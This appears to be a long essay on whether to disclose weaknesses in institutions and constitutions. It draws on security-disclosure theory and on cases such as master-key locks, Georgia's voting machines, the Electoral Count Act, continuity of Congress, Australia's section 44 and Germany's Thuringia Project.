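Telling defenders about a weakness, like telling attackers, adds little if they already knew of the danger or would have found the weakness themselves. A warning is most valuable when it identifies a particular weakness in a system with many hidden ones, and least valuable when there is a single obvious way to attack. Disclosure also helps only if defenders can understand and apply what they learn.

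Whether disclosure helps defenders more also depends on how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, and on whether a solution exists. A superficial change might remove the weakness, or the weakness might be part of the system's basic structure. Defenders can sometimes manage without a fix if they can detect an attack and detection is enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks overwhelm any defence.

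Finally, the fix has to reach the people at risk. A company can fix its website's code in one place, but if thousands of people must each replace a piece of hardware or change a habit, many won't.

Software does well on nearly all of these counts, whereas 1960s research on uranium enrichment did badly on nearly all of them. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

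Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can imitate people and exploit how they deal with each other. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would particularly want to eliminate. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI research. The argument applies at least as strongly to institutions, because their safeguards are partly habits.

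The list does not weight its factors, so two people can agree on every entry and still disagree about whether to publish. It also deliberately leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as public oversight. That is a large omission when the weakness is in a constitution, because citizens have a claim to know how somebody could take power over them. Shapiro and Siegel did count the public's right to know as a benefit, and 85% of the officials they surveyed said it would affect their decision at least a little.

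### Master keys

In many offices and apartment buildings, each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens them all. Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, worked out how someone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make a copy of the master. Schwartz (2003) reported in the New York Times that the method left no sign of tampering and that some locksmiths already knew it.

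AT&T first alerted law enforcement agencies to the flaw in master-keyed locks, describing the technique and the possible defences. There was no single lock maker to tell, because the flaw was in a design that had been in use for over a century. Blaze published the method in a computing journal, but the fact sheet *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* directed readers to a video demonstration whose owner showed it only to qualified security professionals.

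No equivalent of a software patch followed. Blaze wrote that nothing simple would completely prevent the attack short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe use this as an example of a solution that is both costly and hard to spread, since someone would have to visit each building and change the locks. Schneier noted in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that several designs were immune, but few people bought them. He blamed customers who did not understand the risk and locksmiths who knowingly kept selling flawed locks.

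Locksmiths were furious. Years later, in *i was recently reminded of this*, Blaze recalled that the flaw bothered them less than an outsider finding it and making it public. Len Sassaman, who had worked with locksmiths, said he had heard of the technique in 1997. Wagner (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that Blaze deserved the credit if the locksmiths had not published it, and asked what use it was to know of a weakness without warning users or fixing it. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, answered that people in physical security generally doubt that users can judge the threats they face.

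By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, the locksmiths had a better case for secrecy than Wagner allowed. Blaze's method was easy to follow, so publishing it helped thieves who would never have devised it themselves, and the buildings' locks stayed the same. But Blaze thought that criminals and college students must have worked it out long before he did. If so, secrecy had mainly kept customers from learning about it. After publication, a bank or laboratory could decide to stop using master keys, though the tenants of an ordinary apartment building could do little to protect themselves.

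### Georgia's voting machines

Most voters in Georgia make their choices on the ImageCast X, a touchscreen machine made by Dominion that prints a paper ballot. In a lawsuit over the machines' security, a federal court allowed J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan to examine one, which he did with Drew Springall of Auburn University. They submitted their report, *Security Analysis of Georgia's ImageCast X Ballot Marking Devices*, in July 2021. The most serious vulnerability they described could let an attacker spread malicious software from a county's central election computer to its voting machines.

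The court sealed the report, so at first only the judge and the lawyers in the case could read it. In early 2022 the judge allowed the researchers to share it with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. On 3 June 2022 CISA published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities and some protective measures, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities in an election. Voters and local officials now knew roughly what was wrong, while the full report remained sealed.

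Dominion prepared a new version of its software, and the federal Election Assistance Commission certified it in March 2023. The court released a redacted version of the report on 14 June 2023. By then Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, had decided not to install the update until after the presidential election of November 2024. His office argued that updating tens of thousands of machines was too big a job to rush before an election. For almost 17 months before the election, attackers could read most of the report while the machines still ran the old software.

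The state also had an expert assessment on its side, in which MITRE, working for Dominion, judged the attacks impractical under normal election procedures. Halderman and other security specialists objected that MITRE had assumed nobody unauthorised could get near the equipment. Outsiders had already copied election software in Coffee County, Georgia, in January 2021.

The disclosure was careful. The details stayed secret for nearly two years, the government's experts checked them, and the vendor had written a patch before the report came out. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the disclosure still failed at adoption, the last of the defenders' factors. The vendor could not make the state install the patch, and the prospect of publication did not persuade the one official who could. Fixing a weakness in an election law would depend on similar officials and would also require a vote.

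Raffensperger had some reason for caution, since a botched update could have disrupted an election even without an attacker. But keeping the findings sealed for so long did little for voters if the state was going to wait until after the next presidential election to make the repair anyway. The advisory probably helped more, because counties could tighten access to their machines without waiting for the new software.

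### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but in December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against doing so in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. Such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators to limit its spread.

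Some of the first people to learn of the danger might have caused it themselves. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell, and she gave the project up. The group then told everyone at once, releasing a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. There was no finished recipe to withhold, and the group estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

As a defence, they proposed that scientists should not try to build a mirror bacterium, and that funders should not pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems cannot be patched like software, so if someone released a mirror bacterium that behaved as they feared, there might be no adequate response.

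Publishing a warning about a danger that has no cure can be justified, even though Shevlane and Dafoe's factors seem at first to weigh heavily against it. In this case, hardly anybody could act on the warning in the near future, and many scientists were publicly developing relevant techniques without knowing where they might lead. Those scientists were the defenders, and without a warning they could have carried on. However, anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe now knows of another way to do it. That risk grows as the technology gets closer, so it was safest to publish the warning early.

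Something similar may be true of institutional weaknesses that nobody can exploit without more capable AI. Warning people about such a weakness gives attackers little at first and gives slow institutions time to act. The comparison is imperfect because biologists only had to refrain from something, whereas a legislature has to agree on a change and may have much less than a decade to do it.

### A gap in a constitution

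Suppose a finder notices that a country's constitution allows its leader to use some power much more widely than anyone intended, and that a shortage of staff has always kept this from mattering. The finder can check some of the factors in a library, but others depend on what people privately know or would do under pressure.

| Factor | What the finder can judge | What the finder can only guess |
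|---|---|---|
| Attackers would learn of it anyway | Whether a court, law journal or newspaper has already described it | Whether someone near power has noticed it and kept quiet |
| Attackers could use it | Which office holds the power, and what else an abuser would need | How soon AI could replace the missing staff, and whether the remaining staff would obey |
| Defenders would learn of it anyway | Whether legislators or judges have discussed it | Whether they would have noticed it in time |
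| More people would work on a repair | Roughly how many lawyers and officials know the subject | Whether they would stay interested after the news moved on |
| A repair exists | Whether someone can draft wording that closes the gap and leaves legitimate uses alone | Whether courts would enforce that wording in a crisis |
| The repair would take effect | Which votes the change needs, and how long earlier changes took | Whether enough legislators would vote for it |

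The group of possible attackers is unusually small because an attacker needs to hold office. A reader who learns about a gap in presidential powers can do nothing with it unless he is the president or can influence one. The Goldilocks zone therefore contains people who already have some power and have not yet noticed how much further it could go. A published article or a confidential memo to the president's office might reach those people.

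The balance also depends on how specific the disclosure is. Forethought has already published the general idea that cheap AI labour could let governments use dormant powers in full. Repeating it gives attackers little and may lead lawyers in many countries to check their own statutes. A particular clause that nobody has discussed is target-specific information, and the case for withholding it for a while is much stronger.

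As a rough example of how repair speed matters, suppose a gap would be closed in two years if it were published and in ten if it were not. Publishing it would give attackers certain knowledge of the gap for two years. If it stayed unpublished, they would know about it with probability *k* over the ten years, an average of 10*k* dangerous years. Publication is therefore better if *k* is more than 20%. If closing the gap took ten years even after publication, publication could never be better on security grounds.

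Suppose a private report would get the gap closed in four years. That means 4*k* dangerous years, which is always fewer than with silence, and fewer than with publication if *k* is below 50%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a known gap is equally dangerous every year, that *k* stays constant, and that the report's recipients neither leak it nor exploit it.

The finder can roughly estimate the years from how long similar reforms have taken. *k* is much harder to judge, and finders may set it too low, because a weakness that took them months to spot feels like one nobody else has seen. Blaze searched for earlier accounts of the master-key attack and found little, yet an instructor at the lock maker Schlage had been teaching it to locksmiths.

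## Who can fix a constitution, and how long does it take?

Whether a finder should publish a weakness depends partly on how many years the repair would take. Three constitutional weaknesses have histories long enough to measure this. The United States had a badly written law for counting presidential votes, and it still has no reliable way to refill the House of Representatives if an attack kills many members at once. Australia has a clause that bars citizens of other countries from parliament, even those who do not know they hold a second citizenship. Scholars, judges and politicians discussed all three in public, so they are not direct tests of private reporting. But they are good evidence on who had the authority to make a repair, how long it took, and whether anyone could have prepared it in private.

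### Many fixers, each with part of the authority

Sudo had one maintainer, whereas under a constitution several bodies can each change some of the rules, and they need different majorities to do it. *House Vacancies*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, listed three ways to prepare the House for a mass-casualty attack: amend the constitution, pass a federal law, or change the House's rules. Courts can also fix weaknesses, because they decide what unclear text means.

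| Fixer | What it needs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Amending majority | United States: two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states. Australia: a vote in parliament, then a majority of voters nationally and in at least four of the six states | The text of the constitution |
| Ordinary legislature | Usually a majority in each chamber and a signature from the head of state | Laws that fill in what the constitution leaves open, such as how to count votes |
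| One chamber | A majority of its members, often on a proposal from its rules committee | Its own procedures |
| Courts | A case to decide, and a majority of the judges hearing it | The accepted meaning of the text, though not its wording |
| State legislatures and election officials | A state law or an administrative decision | How elections and replacements work in practice |

The bodies with the lowest thresholds can often make only partial repairs. The House can rewrite its procedures in a day, but it cannot appoint a replacement member when the constitution requires an election. A majority large enough to amend the constitution could repair almost anything, but it rarely forms. *House Rejects Amendment To Fix Court At 9 Justices* (Bublé, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the House failed to pass an amendment that would have kept the Supreme Court at its present size.

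Most of the bodies that can fix a constitution are large groups whose members have to agree. Someone who finds a weakness can look up which body has the authority to fix it and still not know whom to write to, since a legislature has no equivalent of a software vendor's address for security reports. The closest thing is probably the chair of the relevant committee, who can often stop a proposal but cannot pass one alone.

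### The Electoral Count Act

Each American state appoints electors, who formally choose the president, and Congress counts their votes. In 1876 several states sent Congress competing sets of votes, which left the result in dispute. Derek Muller, a specialist in election law, told a Senate committee that Congress could not agree on rules in time for the elections of 1880 or 1884. Congress passed the Electoral Count Act in 1887, once Democrats and Republicans had a text they could both accept.

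Section 15 of the Act was supposed to cover a state that sent two sets of votes. If the House and Senate disagreed about which to accept, Congress had to count the set the governor backed under one reading, and neither set under another. A witness told the Senate Rules Committee that one sentence in the Act ran to 275 words.

Warnings about the provision began the year after it passed, when a political scientist called it "almost unintelligible", according to Roll Call's *Old law could leave 2020 presidential race in stalemate* (2020). The law professor Stephen Siegel published a 131-page guide to the Act in 2004. In 2016 Michael Stern, a former lawyer for the House, worked through what would have happened if Florida had sent two sets of votes in 2000, and found nothing in the Act that would have resolved the standoff.

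Fourteen months before the 2020 election, Foley (2019) warned Congress in *Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election* that a candidate who led on election night might fall behind as officials counted the remaining ballots, and that the dispute could reach Congress as two rival sets of electoral votes. The journal version, Foley (2020), used Pennsylvania and Arizona as examples and asked Congress to amend section 15. In the worst case, there would be no agreed president on inauguration day, and the armed forces would not know who was entitled to the nuclear codes.

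Foley publicly identified the law, its flaw and the repair without any embargo, which in software would be called full disclosure. Congress did nothing before the election. By April 2020, a group of 25 legal experts, including Foley, assumed that Congress would not act. Muller told Roll Call that it was hard to interest Congress in a law that had gone more than 130 years without a major problem.

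After losing the election, Donald Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence, who presided over the count on 6 January 2021, to help overturn the result. Pence refused. According to *Who Counts*, he called his role "largely ceremonial" and asked Congress to follow the Act. Congress stopped the count when a mob attacked the Capitol, then resumed and rejected objections to the votes of Pennsylvania and Arizona. Foley's exact scenario did not happen, because no state government sent a rival set of votes and the two chambers agreed. But the Cato Institute, in its guide to reforming the Act, judged that the attempt had exploited ambiguities that Congress had long neglected.

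Foley's article probably gave attackers little new information. Complaints about section 15 had been in print since 1888, and Trump had made unsupported claims about fraud in postal voting as early as 2018.

Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act in December 2022, almost two years after the attack on the Capitol. Levine (2022), in *Electoral Count Act Reform Still Needed for Free and Fair Presidential Elections*, was still urging Congress to act on 12 December. The law confines the vice president to a ceremonial role and makes clearer which certificate from a state counts. An objection now needs the support of a fifth of each chamber, up from one member of each. Sunstein (2023), in *The Rule of Law v. "Party Nature"*, called the reform "a phenomenal achievement" and described it as a response to January 6.

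It may not hold in every case. Siegel argued in 2004 that partisans could game any set of rules in a close election, because Congress already knows each state's result when it decides which votes to count. Foley wanted courts to settle these disputes for a similar reason, arguing in *Reforming the Electoral Count Act* that legislators should bind themselves before they are tempted.

### Refilling the House after an attack

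On 11 September 2001, Brian Baird, then a congressman, was urging people to leave a House office building when he began to wonder how Congress would function if many members died. Norman Ornstein, a political scientist, wondered the same thing when he heard that United 93, a hijacked plane believed to be heading for the Capitol, had crashed in Pennsylvania. The constitution allows only elected members to sit in the House, and special elections take months. The House also needs a majority of its members present to do business. An attack could therefore leave the country without a working legislature during an emergency.

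Ornstein described the problem in a newspaper column a few days later, as he recalled in The Contrarian's *25 Year Later, We Still Haven't Dealt With the Continuity Gaps* (2026). He and Baird had found it independently on the same day, but neither was the first to find it. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2024) counts more than 30 proposed amendments on the subject between 1945 and 1963, when the fear was nuclear war. The Senate passed three of them, by 70 votes to 1 in 1954, 76 to 3 in 1955 and 70 to 18 in 1960. The House took no action on the first two and removed the relevant part of the third.

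Two research institutes set up the Continuity of Government Commission, a private body, in 2002. Its report, *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003), opened with an imagined attack on inauguration day. The commission proposed a constitutional amendment allowing temporary appointments to the House, as Roll Call reported in June 2003 (*Commission Urges Constitutional Amendment Allowing Emergency House Appointments*).

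Some opponents denied that anything needed repair. *Continuity Proposal Nothing But a Threat To the Constitution* (Roll Call, 2003) called the amendment "unnecessary and dangerous". Nobody has ever served as a voting member of the House without winning an election, and opponents valued that record more than a quick way to fill seats. Software makers also dispute whether a reported flaw matters, but here the fixers wanted to keep, as a matter of principle, what the finders saw as a gap. Ornstein blames the amendment's failure mainly on the chairs of the two House committees that had to handle it.

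In 2005 the House did what it could without a constitutional amendment. It adopted a rule that lets surviving members count as a full House after a catastrophe. Congress also passed a law that generally requires states to hold special elections within 49 days once more than 100 seats are vacant. The law was signed on 2 August 2005, nearly four years after the attacks (Petersen and Richardson, *Continuity of Congress*, 2005).

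Both repairs are weak. Baird told a House committee in *Continuity of Government* (2022) that the quorum rule sets no minimum, so a very small group of survivors could act as the House and elect a Speaker. He considers this unconstitutional, although supporters say the rule follows long-standing practice. The election law may be impossible to obey. The Congressional Research Service found that House seats filled by special election since 2002 had stood empty for 136 days on average, and that only four of 110 such elections had met a 49-day limit. In a survey by Congress's auditors for GAO's *Elections* (2024), 19 of the 33 state election officials who replied had not known that the law existed.

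The Constitution still lacked the amendment in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *What happens if we do die?* (2026). The high threshold for amendments only partly explains this. Ornstein's commission also recommended changing the line of presidential succession and creating a backup for the Supreme Court, and Congress has not passed these measures either, though they need only an ordinary law.

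### Section 44 of Australia's constitution

Since 1901, section 44 of Australia's constitution has barred "a subject or a citizen" of a foreign power from sitting in parliament. In July 2017, politicians began to discover that they held a second citizenship through their birthplace or a parent. Fifteen resigned or lost their seats.

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses these events as its main example of a legal zero-day. Under its definition, the flaw must be newly discovered and take effect without a court case. Sadler and Sherburn count about 18 months of disruption, during which the government's majority was in danger.

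The court record fits that description only in part. In *Re Canavan* (2017), the High Court of Australia decided several politicians' cases together on 27 October. It disqualified five of them, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australian High Court finds 5 parliamentarians incapable of being elected*. One of the five, Deputy Prime Minister Barnaby Joyce, had kept his seat until the judgment, so in his case the effect came only with the court's ruling.

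The rule was not new either. The Law Society Journal's *Seven little Australians and counting* describes the judgment as reaffirming *Sykes v Cleary*, decided in 1992. The court settled some points about section 44 for the first time, but people in 2017 were mostly surprised by how many sitting politicians the rule made ineligible, which anyone could have investigated in the previous 25 years.

The government's first response was quick. In November 2017 it introduced a register in which members of parliament had to state where they, their parents and their grandparents were born, and prove that they had renounced any foreign citizenship. Gulf News' *Australia citizenship crisis* reported that the government later extended these disclosures to candidates.

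The constitution was not changed. On 9 May 2018, the High Court of Australia disqualified another senator in *Re Gallagher* (2018). Eight days later, the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters recommended a referendum on section 44 in *Excluded* (2018). Within minutes, a minister said the government was "not inclined" to support one, according to SBS News' *Coalition rejects call for referendum to repeal dual citizenship ban*. In *Constitutional inertia has parliament stuck in the status quo*, Williams (2018) noted that Australians had last approved a constitutional change four decades earlier, and thought that a government's lack of enthusiasm was enough to make success impossible. The Australian Government's formal reply, *Government Response to the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters report* (2024), came six years after the recommendation, and no referendum on section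 44 had been held by then.

### Repair times

People can disagree about which warning was the first serious one, so the dates below use the warning closest to each crisis, with earlier warnings in brackets.

| Weakness | Warning | Misuse or crisis | Stopgap | Lasting repair | From warning to lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw with a 90-day deadline | Private report | None needed | Workaround, if there is one | Patch, usually by the deadline | About 90 days or less |
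| Electoral Count Act | September 2019 (1888) | January 2021 | None that bound Congress to one reading | December 2022 | 3 years 3 months (134 years) |
| Continuity of Congress | September 2001 (1954) | Near miss in September 2001 | 2005 | None by September 2026 | 25 years and counting (72 years) |
| Section 44 | 1992 | July 2017 | November 2017 | None by May 2024 | More than 31 years |

Even the quickest lasting repair took about thirteen times as long as a 90-day software deadline. Most of that time went to waiting for enough legislators to care, since drafting a repair can take only weeks. Australia's register, which needed no referendum, appeared about four months after the first cases.

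The United States and Australia have constitutions that are unusually hard to amend, so the table probably overstates the delay elsewhere. Germany's parliament can change the constitution without a referendum, and did so in 2024 to protect the constitutional court. But such a change still needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which means rival parties have to agree.

### A bill gives the flaw away

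A vendor can write and test a patch in secret, but a legislature generally has to publish the changes it proposes before voting on them. The special-elections law began as a bill whose title said it would require states to fill House vacancies within 21 days "in extraordinary circumstances". Anyone who read the title could infer that no such requirement already existed. The Committee on House Administration's *Continuity in Representation Act of 2003* (2003) then explained the bill at length and included the minority's objections.

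That report appeared on 8 December 2003. In March 2005, the House passed a later version of the bill, with the limit raised to 49 days, by 329 votes to 68. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), a committee added it to a spending bill that June, and it became law in August. Attackers could therefore have read about the problem for almost 20 months before the law took effect, even if nobody had mentioned it before the report.

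Software attackers have to reconstruct a flaw from its patch. An institutional weakness is easier to identify from the bill that would fix it, because the bill is written in ordinary language and legislators give speeches about why it is necessary. The timing is also worse for defenders, because a patch protects users as soon as they install it, while a bill protects nobody until it becomes law. If the bill fails, the weakness remains and the explanation of it stays in the public record.

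An embargo on a legal weakness can therefore last only until someone introduces a bill to fix it. Before that, a small group could check the finding, draft the bill and quietly ask which legislators would support it. In 2022 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, brought together experts with different political views to draft principles for reforming the Electoral Count Act, as *Reforming the Electoral Count Act, Safeguarding the Vote* (2022) describes. That flaw was already widely known, but a similar group could act as coordinator for a secret one, at least until the drafting was done.

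Exposing a weakness matters less if attackers can use it only on certain dates. Congress debated the Electoral Count Act throughout 2022, but the next presidential count was not until January 2025, so a potential attacker could learn a great deal from the debate but could not use it before then. Debate about the continuity of Congress had no such safe interval, because an attack could come on any day.

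Legislators could also try to hide a repair in a large bill. Both the special-elections law and the Electoral Count Reform Act passed as parts of spending acts, although their purposes were public by then. A deliberately unexplained change to the rules of government would be hard to defend to voters, and members might reasonably refuse to support it.

Some details of a repair can stay secret permanently. Since 2003 the Speaker of the House has had to give the clerk an ordered list of members who would take over if the office fell vacant. The names are confidential, so an attacker who reads the public rule learns that successors exist but not who they are.

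### Stopgaps that need no amendment

The 25 experts who gave up on Congress in April 2020 suggested that election scholars agree, before anyone voted, on what the Electoral Count Act meant, so that politicians would have less room to argue afterwards. The Cato Institute notes that Congress adopted the Act's text as its operating procedure shortly before the count in January 2021. This helped with doubts about whether an old law could govern a new Congress's proceedings, but it left the Act's unclear wording unchanged.

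As a more recent stopgap, two members of the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Don Bacon, asked their colleagues in October 2026 to pledge to seat every candidate whose victory a state had certified. NPR's *A congressman wants his House colleagues to pledge to accept election results* (2026) explains that the pledge responds to a fear that a majority might refuse to recognise certified winners when the new House met on 3 January 2027. The election-law scholar Rick Hasen called this "very far-fetched" because the public reaction would be enormous. Gottheimer answered that the January 6 riot had seemed just as far-fetched beforehand.

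A pledge can be ready in days and may make misuse more embarrassing. But it binds only those who sign, and anyone planning to misuse the rule is unlikely to sign. It also draws attention to the weakness.

Australia's register looks like a better trade-off because it makes politicians check their citizenship early, when the problem is still easy to correct, and does not depend on anyone's restraint in a crisis. It works because people can usually look up a second citizenship and renounce it. A register would do much less about an official who intends to abuse a power.

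### Did the warnings speed up any repair?

In all three cases, the main repairs came only after misuse, a crisis or a near miss. Decades of criticism did not change section 15, and neither did Foley's precise warning before an election in which the danger was easy to see. The near miss of 2001 led to partial repairs of the House within four years, and then the pressure faded. Baird told Congress in 2022 that practical solutions had existed for two decades and that the remaining question was whether it had the will to adopt them. A letter quoted by The Washington Times (2021) had called the unrepaired gaps "invitations to future attacks", but it did not lead to repairs either.

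A crisis doesn't guarantee speed either. After the disputed election of 1876, Congress took more than ten years to pass the Electoral Count Act, and the country held two more presidential elections in the meantime.

The warnings may still have saved time once legislators were ready to act. By 2021 scholars had been studying the Act for years, so Congress had detailed accounts of its flaws and possible fixes. The reform dealt with both the rival sets of votes that Foley had worried about and the vice president's role, which Trump had tried to exploit. No one can know how much longer the drafting would have taken without that earlier work.

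These cases are also famous partly because the repairs came late. A weakness that officials fixed soon after a quiet warning would attract little attention, so warnings probably work more often than they did in these cases.

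## What happened when German scholars published weaknesses before elections?

In 2023 a group of German scholars began searching the institutions of Thuringia, a state in eastern Germany, for weaknesses, hoping that politicians would repair them before the state election on 1 September 2024. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) led the polls there with about 30%. The scholars published the weaknesses they found and told the state parliament how to fix them. Parliament did not act in time, and at its first session after the election an AfD politician exploited one of the weaknesses much as the scholars had predicted.

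Critics of the Electoral Count Act mostly wrote articles and waited. The German scholars looked for weaknesses systematically, talked to officials in the institutions concerned, and worked towards a fixed date, so their project is a closer test of whether coordinated vulnerability disclosure can work for a constitution.

### The Thuringia Project

The scholars worked for a constitutional law website founded by Maximilian Steinbeis, a lawyer and writer. In 2019 he published an essay about a populist chancellor who takes control of Germany's constitutional court and replaces the constitution. Many people told him the scenario was totally unrealistic, according to The Irish Times' *German constitutional expert sounds AfD alarm*.

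The team picked Thuringia because politics there was especially unstable. The state government had no majority in parliament, and AfD members had already helped to elect a premier in 2020 (Zillessen 2025, *Die vorbereitete Demokratie*). The team chose a single state so it could study the rules in detail.

The team had little more than a year before the election, too little time for slow grant applications, so it began by asking the public for money. Verfassungsblog's *Das Thüringen-Projekt* (2025), the project's final report, puts the total cost at 708,080 euros over 18 months. Foundations eventually paid 435,000 euros of that. The team grew to 15 staff and volunteers and held 140 conversations with people in politics, administration, the courts, universities and cultural institutions.

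*Rechtsstaatliche Resilienz in Thüringen stärken* (Beck, Jaschinski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team developed its scenarios. The team started with strategies that parties had used in countries such as Hungary and Poland. It worked out with local experts how a party could do the same under Thuringian law, then went back to people inside the institutions to ask whether each scenario was legally and politically plausible.

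These conversations partly served as a private report, because an official who took part learned about weaknesses in his own institution. But the team published its findings as it went along, in 99 blog posts, a book and a podcast, and Steinbeis turned the research into a play. That is closer to full disclosure than to coordinated disclosure. The scholars had not chosen their deadline, election day, and could not extend it.

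In April 2024 Beck and colleagues presented seven recommendations to the state parliament. One was a fallback procedure for appointing judges to the state's constitutional court, because appointments need a two-thirds majority in parliament and a party with more than a third of the seats could block them all. Another recommendation would have stopped a premier from cancelling the treaties behind public broadcasting without asking parliament. A third concerned the election of parliament's president, roughly the equivalent of a speaker.

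### A rule that did not say who

In Thuringia the largest group in parliament had the right to nominate the speaker. If its candidate lost, the same person could by custom stand once more. For further ballots, the rules provided that new candidates "can be proposed" but did not specify who could propose them.

The speaker would normally settle such a doubt, but a new parliament does not have one yet. Its oldest member chairs the first session and interprets the rules. Beck and colleagues warned that an oldest member from an authoritarian party could declare that only the largest group could nominate a speaker, however often its candidates lost. Parliament cannot start work without a speaker, so the other parties would have to accept that group's candidate or go without a functioning parliament.

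A smaller gap concerned runoffs. A general rule on parliamentary elections provided for a runoff if several candidates stood and none won a majority. The section on speakers did not mention that rule, so a hostile chair could claim it did not apply.

The speaker's office is worth contesting because its holder influences whom parliament's administration hires, and many of the administration's staff were about to retire. The speaker also has to sign laws before they can take effect, and could delay the government's legislation for months by insisting on a right to review it.

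The recommended repair replaced "can be proposed" with a statement that all groups may propose candidates, and added one sentence applying the runoff rule. Parliament could make this change to its own rules without amending the constitution. Beck and colleagues wrote that no law could prevent the election of an authoritarian speaker, because only the members could do that. The new wording would just give the other parties a fair chance to agree on someone else.

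### 26 September 2024

The AfD won the most seats in the election, 32 of 88, and the oldest member of parliament, Jürgen Treutler, belonged to the party. By now the other parties wanted to change the nomination rule. The centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU) and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a new left-wing populist party, asked parliament to do so before it elected a speaker. Treutler refused to let members vote on this, and the session broke off without a result after hours of argument and interruptions.

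According to Verfassungsblog, the scholars' scenario came true almost exactly. They had expected the dispute to start after the AfD's candidate had lost two ballots, but it started before the first. The other parties were trying to carry out the repair on the day itself, which gave the chair something to obstruct.

The CDU group went to the state's constitutional court. On 27 September the court ruled that parliament could decide on its own rules before choosing a speaker, and that Treutler had to let it vote. The next day the members changed the rule and elected Thadäus König of the CDU. Steinbeis said in Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Resilience of democracy* (2025) that the AfD reacted by portraying the court as biased and corrupt.

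The lasting repair took two days once a court intervened. That depended on the court having enough judges to decide the case overnight, and on Treutler obeying the ruling. The paper's first recommendation was meant to protect this court from a blockade, which the AfD now had enough seats to attempt.

### Why the repair came late

The policy paper came out 162 days before the failed session, well over the 90 days that Project Zero allowed a software vendor. The proposed change was tiny, and the scholars had already written the text. Verfassungsblog reports that a majority for the change formed only when it was too late to prevent anything, but does not explain which parties held back or why.

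Part of the explanation is probably that the government had no majority and needed opposition votes for any change. Any party that hoped to come first also had some reason to keep the largest group's privilege. Many people did not believe the danger was real. Zillessen recalls that the team often heard, especially at the start, that such things could not happen in an established democracy. Steinbeis told The Irish Times that lawyers learn to examine what has already happened, which makes them poor at imagining what might happen next.

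Publication put far less pressure on Thuringia's politicians than it puts on a software vendor, and only an election result produced a majority for changing the rule. The scholars are probably right that an earlier change would have spared the state the spectacle, though a chair willing to ignore the majority might have found another rule to argue about.

The election also made some other repairs much harder. Amending Thuringia's constitution takes two-thirds of the members, so the AfD could now veto any recommendation that required an amendment, including part of the one on the constitutional court. Unlike a software attacker, someone who attacks a constitution can win a vote on the repair at the next election, and a repair that had only been slow may then become impossible.

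### Did the scholars give the AfD the idea?

The order of events looks bad for the scholars. In November 2023 Steinbeis and the law professor Jelena von Achenbach published an article arguing that an AfD takeover could begin with the office of speaker, earlier than many people thought. In April 2024 the policy paper described the oldest member's role. In September the oldest member did more or less what it had described.

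The session would have resembled the scenario even if the AfD had worked out the idea for itself. Only evidence of how the party planned the session, such as internal messages or an account from someone who was there, could show whether it took the idea from the scenario.

The AfD may not have needed the scholars' publication to find the weakness. The unclear sentence was in public rules, and lawyers had already noticed it. Beck and colleagues cite two commentaries on the state constitution, from 2023 and 2024. One supported the other groups' right to nominate after the largest group's candidate had failed, and the other discussed the doubt about when the largest group's privilege ended. The AfD also had its own lawyers and an interest in how the first session would go. So *k*, the chance that attackers already knew of the weakness, was probably high.

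Steinbeis doubts that there was much to give away. Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, asked him whether he was like a white-hat hacker, who looks for flaws to fix them. He saw some truth in the comparison but thought it misleading. Nobody needs specialist knowledge to crack these systems, he said, because the weak points are often fairly obvious to anyone who asks how an institution could be misused. He thinks authoritarian populists already look at institutions this way. They consider themselves the people's true representatives, so they don't need institutions to make their power legitimate and treat them as tools for winning and keeping it.

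Steinbeis published the scenarios himself, so he is not a neutral judge of whether publishing them did harm. In the same interview he called some of the findings astonishing, citing the inconspicuous office of the oldest member. The two statements are compatible if the hard part is learning to look at rules as an attacker would. Publication could still teach that to people who had never thought of it.

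If he is right, secrecy helps less here than in software. A motivated party will find the gap by reading the rules, so an embargo mostly hides it from officials and voters who have not thought to look. This argument is strongest for short public texts like parliamentary rules, and weaker for gaps that only insiders can see or that depend on how several laws interact.

### Repairs in Berlin and two other states

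The best example of prevention comes from the federal level. Parliament elects judges to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court by a two-thirds majority, so parties have to agree on candidates. But ordinary law set the number of judges and the rules for appointing them, so a government with a simple majority could have added judges or rewritten the procedure. Poland had shown the danger when its governing party began neutralising the country's constitutional court straight after winning the 2015 election. Beck and colleagues noted that the court was still causing trouble for the government that took over when that party lost power.

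The federal justice ministry was already working on a fix in April 2024. Steinbeis testified as an expert at a parliamentary hearing on 13 November, and in December parliament amended the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, to include the size and structure of the Federal Constitutional Court and its judges' terms of office. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former justice minister, writes in her foreword to Zillessen's book that members of parliament drew on the project's expertise. The amendment might have passed without the project, because other people had been calling for the same change.

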